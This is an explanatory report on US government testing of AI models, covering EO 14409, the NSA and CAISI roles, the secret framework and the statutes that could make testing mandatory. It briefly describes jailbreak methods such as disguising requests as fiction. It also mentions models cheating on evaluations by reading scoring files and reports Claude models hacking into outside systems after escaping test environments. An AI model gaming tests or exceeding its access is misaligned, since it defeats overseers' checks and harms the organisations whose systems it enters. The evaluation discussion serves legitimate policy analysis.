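# Government testing of every developer's AI models: what an executive-order mandate would require and whether one test can fit all

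## What it means for a government to test an AI model

When a government tests an AI model, public agencies or people working for them examine a trained AI program to find out what it can do, how it tends to act and how well its developer has guarded it against misuse. In the United States, developers take part in this testing by agreement. A mandate would make it a legal duty. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department run mandatory reviews of advanced AI systems. A President might instead try to impose such a duty on every developer by executive order. What that would involve depends on a few terms that people often use loosely, starting with "model".

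### Model and system

An AI model is a trained program made up mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which it uses to compute an output from an input. The developer sets these numbers by training the program on data. Customers use an AI system, such as a chatbot or coding assistant, which combines the model with standing instructions, tools such as a web browser or command line, filters that screen inputs and outputs, and an interface. The same model can be used in many systems. If an engineer removes a filter or adds a command line, the same weights will produce different results, so a test score describes a model in a particular set-up.

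Official documents do not consistently distinguish AI models from AI systems. EO 14409, the June 2026 order that set up voluntary testing, provides for a process to assess the cyber capabilities of "AI models". *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service explainer for members of Congress, describes the same process as deciding whether an "AI system" qualifies. The inconsistency does little harm in a voluntary scheme but could matter a good deal in a compulsory one, because a duty on models falls on the companies that train them, while a duty on systems could reach any firm that builds a product on someone else's model.

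### One task, from prompt to score

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, describes AI evaluations as a way to assess and compare how models perform on different tasks. The following invented example is simpler than most real ones, but it shows how an evaluation works.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can break into a badly built website. The tester sets up a small site on a computer with no internet connection and plants a flaw in its login form. The form puts whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, so a visitor who types a fragment of database code can make the database run it. The tester also hides a string of random letters, called a flag, in the database.

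A piece of software called a harness then carries messages between the model and the sealed computer. It gives the model a prompt such as "The website at this address holds a secret string. Find it using no more than fifty commands." The model outputs a command, the harness runs it and sends back the output, and the model outputs another. Early commands might fetch the login page. A later one might submit a stray quotation mark and bring back a database error, which is evidence of the flaw, and one after that might use the flaw to print the database's contents. When the model submits a string, a short scoring program compares it with the hidden one and records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

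One run is weak evidence of a model's ability because the output varies from run to run. If the model finds the flag in seven of ten runs, it scores 70%, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is about 35% to 93%. A benchmark narrows the uncertainty by collecting many such tasks under a fixed scoring rule.

A low score also needs careful reading, since an attacker can try again. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. A score of zero may mean that the model lacks the skill, or that it refused the task, ran out of commands, or received too little elicitation, which is the tester's effort to bring out its full ability.

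### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

The same website can serve three different inquiries, depending on what the tester changes and what the tester counts.

To measure capability, meaning what a model can do, the tester needs the model not to refuse, because a refusal to attack the website doesn't show how well the model could do it. This explains a term in the agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026 with CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. Developers may hand over versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

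Capability tests can also include a person. They then measure "uplift", the difference the model makes to what its user achieves. If 15 of 50 novices find the flag with the model's help and 5 of 50 find it without, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Methods for measuring uplift are still under discussion. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) requests public comment on a draft document. ("SI" is the US government's new abbreviation for AI.) Capability tests can also cover subjects other than hacking. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports on DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risk a model poses in chemistry.

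Behaviour is what the model tends to do when it has a choice. The tester might give it a harmless job, such as repairing the login form, and count how often it also copies the customer records. Or the tester might keep the original task and check how the model got its point, since a model that finds the flag by opening the scoring program's files has not broken into anything. "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations", a post on CAISI's research blog, covers this kind of behaviour. A highly skilled model can still do badly on these tests, and may be more likely to.

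Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to stop misuse. To test them, the tester takes the system as customers get it and poses as a criminal, asking for help with a break-in first plainly and then in disguise, perhaps as a scene in a novel or a series of harmless-looking fragments. The main measure is the share of requests that get through. Repeated attempts matter here too. If safeguards block 98% of attempts, at least one of fifty independent attempts will get through about 64% of the time.

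The same model can do well on one of the three and badly on another. A model might find the flag in nine runs out of ten with its safeguards off, never touch the scoring program, and give working help in response to 40 of 100 disguised requests. That model is highly capable and well behaved, but its safeguards are poor. A much weaker model might have no safeguards and still worry nobody, because it cannot find the flag. A single mark of "pass" or "fail" would hide these differences. It is also unclear whether a high capability score should count as a pass, since a company looking for holes in its own website wants a high score, while an official worried about criminals would prefer a low one.

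In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) traces official alarm to that announcement. The test that followed also focuses on capability. EO 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, defines a "covered frontier model" by its cyber capabilities, so a model with modest cyber skills and terrible safeguards would fall outside the category.

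### What an executive order is

An executive order is a written directive from the President. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, notes that neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term or grants a general power to issue such orders, although everyone accepts that the power exists. George Washington issued one of the first when he asked his department heads to report on their affairs. Executive orders are still naturally suited to instructing people who work for the President. According to an older Congressional Research Service overview, they usually affect private individuals only indirectly, and the President has no authority over citizens and their rights except where the Constitution or a statute grants it.

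A President can thus order agencies to build a test, run it and report by a certain date. But an order requiring a company to submit its model has legal force only if the President already has the power to require it. In practice, the power to impose this sort of duty on private business must come from a statute in which Congress has delegated it. Congress can also authorize an order afterwards by ratifying it, Richards adds, and courts can review whether an order stays within the law.

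A recent order on vocabulary shows the limits. On 29 September 2026 President Trump directed every federal agency to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, the change covers agencies' letters, websites, reports and policy documents. It does not change the legal definition of AI, because that definition is in a statute. The President's science adviser has 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress to consider.

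On the same day, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*) on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These commitments create no duty to submit a model for testing, although the presidential and company signatures can make the accord look like regulation.

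Executive orders are also easy to undo, since a later President can generally revoke them. President Biden signed EO 14110, a broad order on AI safety, on 30 October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A later President could end a testing program the same way if it rested on an order alone.

### Who does the testing

NIST develops measurement methods and standards for American industry. Its *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) describes the agency's AI work as measurement and standards that others can build on to test and evaluate AI.

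CAISI is the part of NIST that tests frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST says followed from Biden's 2023 order. By June 2025 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Since the order on vocabulary, it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, the name used in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), though CAISI is still more familiar. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) calls it "tiny" and says it lacks a permanent leader.

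The National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, leads the classified testing under EO 14409, and its director decides which models count as covered. Outsiders can see little of how this works. The White House finalized the accompanying voluntary framework in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

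UK AISI, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, tests models by agreement with their developers, and has also done joint work with CAISI.

### "Regardless of developer or input"

A demand that government test AI models "regardless of developer or input" contains three separate requirements, and meeting one does not mean meeting the others.

One view is that testing should cover every developer. CAISI's agreements cover five. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 and later renegotiated, and that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. The Congressional Research Service notes that a voluntary scheme has gaps whenever a major developer declines to join. Some developers are also abroad, where an American invitation may have little influence and an American order may be hard to enforce.

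Another requirement is that testing should go ahead with or without the developer's cooperation. Even where testing is called voluntary, the government can already evaluate some models without that cooperation. NIST records that CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, so a tester needs no permission. Testing their safeguards is less informative, however, because users can remove them. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, so an outsider has nothing to test before release and can afterward test only the product as sold, including its filters. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking under EO 14409. That seems to be a correct reading of the order, but the NSA would still need someone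 to give it access to an unreleased closed model.

The last requirement concerns the kinds of input a model accepts, which may include text, images, audio, code and the results of using tools. Each gives an attacker a separate way in. A filter that catches a typed request for help with a break-in may miss the same words in a photograph of a handwritten note. When a model uses a browser, the pages it opens are also input, and a malicious page can contain hidden instructions. A model that accepts only text cannot take a test made of images, so "every kind of input" cannot mean giving every model the same test. The workable reading is that each model should be tested on every kind it accepts. With five kinds of input and three objects of testing, that means up to fifteen tests per model on a single subject such as hacking, and chemistry would need its own set. EO 14409 limits its benchmarking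 to cyber capabilities and contains no instruction about kinds of input.

### Chronology

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs EO 14110.
- August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic sign testing agreements.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump rescinds EO 14110.
- June 2025: The former AI Safety Institute already bears the name CAISI.
- April 2026: Anthropic limits the release of Mythos Preview.
- 5 May 2026: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign testing agreements.
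- 2 June 2026: Trump signs EO 14409, which sets up voluntary testing.
- August 2026: The White House finalizes the voluntary framework without publishing it.
- 29 September 2026: Trump orders agencies to say "super intelligence"; six companies sign the White House Accord.
- 24 November 2026: NIST requests comment on its uplift draft.
- Early December 2026: A federal testing mandate remains a proposal.

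## What the United States asks of developers now

The federal government currently invites developers to have their AI models tested. The terms are in section 3 of EO 14409, which the White House issued on 2 June 2026. That section takes up less than a page. The rest of the order covers government network defence, a clearinghouse for software flaws, cybersecurity hiring and the prosecution of people who use AI to break into computers.

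### Section 3, clause by clause

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks, had 60 days to set up the scheme. They had to consult several other officials, including the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST. The text does not mention CAISI, which already tested frontier models by agreement with their developers.

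Under clause (a), the agencies must build a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The benchmark covers only hacking, so the scheme would not cover a model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent but was poor at hacking.

The order does not set the threshold. It leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA's director and others. Read strictly, that phrase covers only the choice of threshold. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, assumes that the director also has the final say on each model, and since the NSA leads the testing, it is hard to see who else would.

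According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the threshold is classified too, and agencies will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A company may therefore not know in advance whether its next model will exceed the threshold. Ropes & Gray's lawyers add that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria, though it usually can when an agency sets a standard. They also expect trouble with foreign developers, whose own governments may object if they hand a model to an American intelligence agency.

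Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework that the agencies must design with developers. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model. It may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It may also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", outside organizations that receive the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

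The order's 30-day period ends on the date when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe it as a review before public release, which may come much later. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 June and to the public on 1 August. The government's access could begin on 2 May. If the period ended at public release instead, access would begin on 2 July, a month after the banks had started using the model.

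The 30-day limit applies only to that step. The order sets no deadline for telling a developer whether its model is covered or for agreeing on the partners, so a developer that wants a quick answer can't hold officials to one. The order also includes no instruction about what should happen if the model does alarmingly well at hacking.

In return, the developer gets closer cooperation on security. But it may face more probing questions, according to the Congressional Research Service, about the model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The government would also hold sensitive model details that hackers would like to steal.

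Clause (c), the one people quote most, bars anyone from reading section 3 as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. It does not ban licensing under other laws, and section 5 preserves whatever powers statutes already give an agency. The Commerce Department could still use export controls against a developer, and did so that same month.

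Section 5 also states that the order gives no one a right to enforce it in court. A company that felt pressured into testing could not sue for a breach of clause (c), but it could still argue that the agency had no statutory power to pressure it.

### How the order took shape

The order grew out of stricter proposals. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reported that at the start of May 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director was discussing a plan to require the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models for federal, state and local government. Bloomberg's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026) relayed news of a broader proposal for a government review process for new models. It also said officials had described some of the government's plans to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in meetings.

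The Pentagon plan would have placed the duty to test on a government department, and a developer with no public-sector customers could have ignored it. If officials ever seriously intended to require approval of new models in general, they had dropped the idea within days. On 8 May, Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reported that the draft order would not require government approval.

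Axios reported that economic and technology advisers worried about delays to new products, while national security officials worried about a major cyberattack using AI. Defense One (2026) described a debate over whether the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies should oversee evaluations. Representative Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, thought it would be "insane" not to give the NSA access to the most capable hacking tools. The signed order settled the oversight debate largely in the NSA's favour and left NIST with a consulting role.

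The draft that companies saw in the third week of May had a 90-day review period. SiliconANGLE (2026) described this as at least 90 days before release, but Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) described it as up to 90. Axios' source doubted that the Treasury had any expertise in the subject and asked whether a company that had given a model to Washington could still share it with allied countries for their own tests. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, the draft put off deciding what to do about a model that the vetting found dangerous. The signed order also leaves that open.

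The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on 21 May, but Trump called it off about three hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, played key roles in the lobbying against the order, according to Kahn (2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). SiliconANGLE also lists Elon Musk among the opponents and OpenAI among the supporters.

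The text they stopped already disclaimed any mandatory authority (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Twelve days later, Trump signed a revised version without a ceremony.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with much of the revision. It reports that he secured the 30-day period, an understanding that the order would apply only to advanced models, and a voluntary framework when some people were pushing for a mandatory one. It also reports that he and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pressed for the wording of clause (c). Axios seems to give Sacks too much credit for keeping the scheme voluntary, given what the May draft already contained. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, found the order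 much the same as the earlier drafts apart from the cut from 90 days to 30.

On the day of the signing, the White House posted, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models." It said that doing so would chill free speech and innovation. The White House therefore limited coverage deliberately, and a plan to test every developer's models would have to reverse that choice.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it a step in the right direction but told O'Brien that giving the NSA's director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent". He feared that a government could use that discretion against a company it was already fighting, and named Anthropic as an example.

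### The framework of August 2026

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete but would not describe it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so observers had expected to read it. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

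The next day officials went through the document with a group of companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among them. The word "baffling" comes from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to governing such an important technology by rules that were both secret and voluntary.

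Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. The order bases coverage on cyber capabilities, whereas the framework's "national security risks" could include chemistry or biology. The framework also leaves out open models, although the order makes no distinction between open and closed ones.

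Excluding open-weight models leaves a large gap. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so only a test before release could affect the decision to publish. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) suggests a motive for the exclusion. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, wants American open-source AI to become a leading choice worldwide, and a government review might slow its adoption.

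The leaked terms on handling are more specific. During the 30 days, only a limited number of employees could open the model, which would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to public release rather than early versions. This makes the test results more likely to apply to the finished product, but it also leaves the developer less time to fix any problems.

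Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick jointly lead the review, according to Gao (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Gao also reports that five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the meeting to ask what criteria it used to evaluate models.

Testing that was previously more open may also have become more secretive. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings from tests of frontier models. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) connects these reports with the order, which the President had signed shortly before.

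### What the lawsuit produced

In August Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to release records unless an exemption applies. On 1 September it sued the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. It wanted the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Later that month, more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right urged the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

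A first batch of 132 pages arrived within two weeks, nearly all of it blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The pages showed little more than that the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the correspondence.

The two sides then reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October it withheld all 30 of the records it had found, 60 pages in total. It did have to supply an index describing them, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes:

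- A seven-page document dated 31 July 2026 has the title "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, includes discussion of legal authority between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.
- Another 28 records, 46 pages in all, are messages to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September. They identify trusted partners whom the government had cleared for early access to a covered model.

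The index is more useful than the blacked-out pages. The messages to companies show that officials were approving trusted partners by 25 June, more than a month before they finished the framework. The draft order dates from three days after the cancelled ceremony, and the government identified it as the record covered by the request about legal authority. If agencies hold a fuller legal justification for the scheme, they did not list it.

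The government relied partly on Exemption 1, which protects properly classified information, in refusing to release the framework itself, although in August an official had defended the secrecy in terms that implied the framework was unclassified. Parts of it may be classified, or officials may have classified it later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions as of 6 November.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. It also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and was still keeping this heavier regulation secret.

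### The NSA's wish for "all the models"

In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* explains why this may be less than a demand for universal testing. "Access" could mean using a model through its developer's service, running a copy on government computers, or using a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say whether any company had given the agency an unreleased model.

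The NSA also wants these models for its own work. A national security directive from June requires intelligence and defence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay. The NSA was already experimenting with versions of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

This gives the agency expertise, and VandeHei considers it the only federal body with the skill and staff to test the top models. It also gives the agency an interest in the result, because the NSA both tests models and uses them. A model that is very good at breaking into computers is therefore both a danger for the NSA to contain and a valuable tool for its own work.

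### The accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, covers more subjects than EO 14409 but gives the government less to do. Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies should set up when they train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
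2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The concern about unintended hacking came from recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents.

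None of the four layers involves a public official. The company monitors its own model, and the outside auditor examines the company's controls rather than testing the model. An auditor might confirm that a company runs a hacking test before every release, keeps the results and sends them to the board, but still not know whether the test was any good. A government tester would run its own test and compare the model's score with those of other companies' models.

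The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord acknowledges that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

### Whether companies can say no

Critics argue that testing under EO 14409 is voluntary in name only. Ropes & Gray's lawyers say, more cautiously, that when most of an industry joins a voluntary scheme, taking part tends to become the expected standard of care, and a company that stays out may face informal pressure or damage to its reputation. In Gao's report, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a system of "soft compliance" in which a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides its model is a national security risk. Protect Democracy's lawsuit refers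 to a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

The order's text does not support this view, since it does not require developers to submit models or penalize them for withholding them. The events of summer 2026 support it better. In June the administration used export controls to force Anthropic's strongest models off the market. Gao reports that late that month OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, with officials approving access case by case. This fits the index in the lawsuit, where the messages about trusted partners begin on 25 June. Forlini dates the model's debut to 9 July and notes that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

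These cases are evidence of different things. Google may simply have wanted to cooperate. OpenAI accepted a costly restriction on request about two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a competitor, and the timing very probably influenced its decision. Anthropic had no choice, but it was compelled by export law, not EO 14409. VandeHei's report of rejected models would be the strongest evidence if it were more detailed. He does not name the models or explain what legal power the government used, and some of them may be the cases already mentioned.

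VandeHei also reported an episode that suggests companies can decline government requests. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, but he could not establish that all of them did.

Developers' participation is weak evidence that they are under pressure, because the leading companies mostly favour testing. Several were already submitting models to CAISI before the order. According to Gao, Anthropic wants mandatory tests and would give the government power to block dangerous models. A developer refusing to submit a covered model and releasing it anyway would be more informative, but no such case has come to light.

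The pressure to accept testing seems to vary by developer. For the few companies with the most capable closed models, refusal now looks so risky that calling the testing "voluntary" is misleading. The framework puts no such pressure on developers of open-weight models, because it excludes them, and companies with less advanced systems will probably never hear from the testers. The companies under pressure also lack protections that a legal mandate would normally provide, such as a published threshold and a decision they could challenge in court.

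## Whether an executive order can make testing compulsory

President Trump or a successor could replace EO 14409 with an order that requires testing, and could drop clause 3(c). The new order would still need to be based on a statute. The main candidates are the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency economic powers and the government's power as a customer, none of which Congress designed for AI models.

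Whether an executive order can make testing compulsory also depends on which duty it imposes. A duty to report would require a developer to send officials test results, perhaps from tests it ran itself. A duty to provide access would require it to let government testers use the model, either by giving them a copy of the weights or by connecting them to its own computers. A duty to wait would bar it from releasing the model until officials approved it. Existing law supports a duty to report fairly well, but its support for a duty to provide access is doubtful. It contains no general duty to wait, though export controls can come close to one.

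### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to steer industry during the Korean War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I lets the President make companies put defence contracts ahead of other work, Title III lets him subsidize production, and Title VII contains general provisions.

Section 705, in Title VII of the Defense Production Act, best suits a testing mandate. It lets the President obtain information from any person, require reports, and inspect records, premises and property, as far as this helps to administer the Act. It also covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Officials could use it to demand the results of a developer's tests. It is less clear whether they could demand new tests, since a power to obtain information most naturally covers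 information that already exists. A person who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, which is a light penalty for a large company.

A President could rely on the word "property" in the same section to require developers to hand over their models. If an official may inspect a factory's machines, perhaps he may also inspect a model on a developer's computers, and running a test is arguably a form of inspection. This reading stretches the clause a long way, and no court has endorsed it.

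Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the NSA could also place a priority order for a month's access to a model, and the developer would have to accept it ahead of other customers' orders. But unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, its regulations let a company turn down an order for something it does not supply, and a developer could argue that it does not supply unreleased models. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to obtain Anthropic's models on terms the company had refused. It then turned to other sanctions, so the courts never examined whether the Act could be used this way.

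Title II of the original Act let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed the title to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

The Act is weakest as a basis for making developers delay a release. Title I lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities, and a lawyer might stretch that power to cover a ban on release. But the President can control how a material is distributed in the civilian market only after finding that it is both scarce and critical. A finished model is not scarce in any ordinary sense, because copying it costs almost nothing.

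The Act also keeps expiring. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, by Taxpayers for Common Sense's count, and let it lapse in October and November 2025. It was next due to expire on 30 September 2026, but the President signed a stopgap funding law on 2 September (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). A draft of that law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the Act's expiry to 11 December 2026, and the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* also lists the Act among the extensions. In early December the Act therefore had only days left unless Congress extended it again.

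A lapse would affect the Act's powers differently. According to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, agencies could not issue new priority contracts but could arguably place new orders under some existing ones. Section 705 has its own time limit, which runs for two years after the Act ends, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* does not list it among the provisions exempt from the expiry date. A developer that received a demand for test results during a lapse could therefore reasonably argue that the power had expired.

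H.R. 7688, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026, would extend the Act to September 2031 but limit the Title I priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. If the bill became law, a President would have to declare an emergency before using priority orders to obtain models. As of August, the Congressional Research Service knew of no matching Senate bill.

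### What EO 14110 compelled

President Biden applied the Act's information-gathering power to AI developers in October 2023. Section 4.2 of EO 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The term meant large, general models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, who held the weights, and how the model had performed in red-team tests.

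Until Commerce wrote a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genes and proteins, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too.

The order required companies to report the results of "relevant" red-team tests and told NIST to write guidance on how to do them. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software attacks and self-replication. A developer that had run none would have had no results to report. The order did not send government testers into companies or stop a developer from releasing a model after reporting an alarming result.

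In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Act to compel developers to report. In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. The bureau expected the rule to affect at most about 15 companies. Comments closed in October, and the bureau had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

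Opponents objected that Congress wrote the Act to get industry to produce things the country needs. EO 14110 placed no orders with industry and relieved no shortage, and it required continuing reports about the safety of commercial products. Its drafters tried to meet this objection by presenting the reports as a way to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI" for national defence and other purposes. The argument is respectable, though the wording sounds strained. The bureau has surveyed defence-related industries under the Act for decades, and a military that depends on AI models needs to know whether they work and whether a thief could copy them. A one-off survey would probably survive a legal challenge. Permanent quarterly reporting is harder to defend as a study of industry, and no court ruled on it before the order was revoked.

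The revocation removed President Biden's instruction but did not change section 705. A later President could issue a similar order while the Act remains in force, but it would give government testers no more access to models than the original did.

### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority over exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Congress gave this authority no expiry date. An exporter of a controlled item needs a licence, so among existing powers this is the most natural way to make a developer wait for approval. Commerce can also attach conditions to a licence, which might include providing test results or access to the model.

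The power covers only exports, so a developer that offered its model only to American citizens inside the United States would need no licence. Few developers could work that way. Under Commerce's rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States, so a company may need a licence to share it with its own foreign staff. Checking every customer's nationality is harder still, which is why the June 2026 directive to Anthropic took its models off the market for everyone.

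That directive achieved what no other government power had, but its legal basis is uncertain. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a commentary from a legal research institute, describes the outcome as a de facto licensing regime that rested on ad hoc and potentially questionable authorities. One doubt is whether access to a chatbot counts as an "export", since the user receives text but not the model's weights. Commerce had earlier advised companies that letting a customer use software on a remote server does not export the software to that customer.

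Commerce's regulations do not cover published technology that anyone can freely obtain, which includes open-weight models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025. Commerce could change the exemption by regulation, but it would then have to argue that Americans need a licence to publish model weights online.

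### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the President powers once he declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. He can then block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and can require reports about them. The statute is permanent, but each emergency ends after a year unless he renews it.

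EO 14110 used these powers to direct Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their computers to train large models that could be used for hacking. Commerce proposed the rule in January 2024. It would have required reports on the customer and the training run, but no test of the resulting model.

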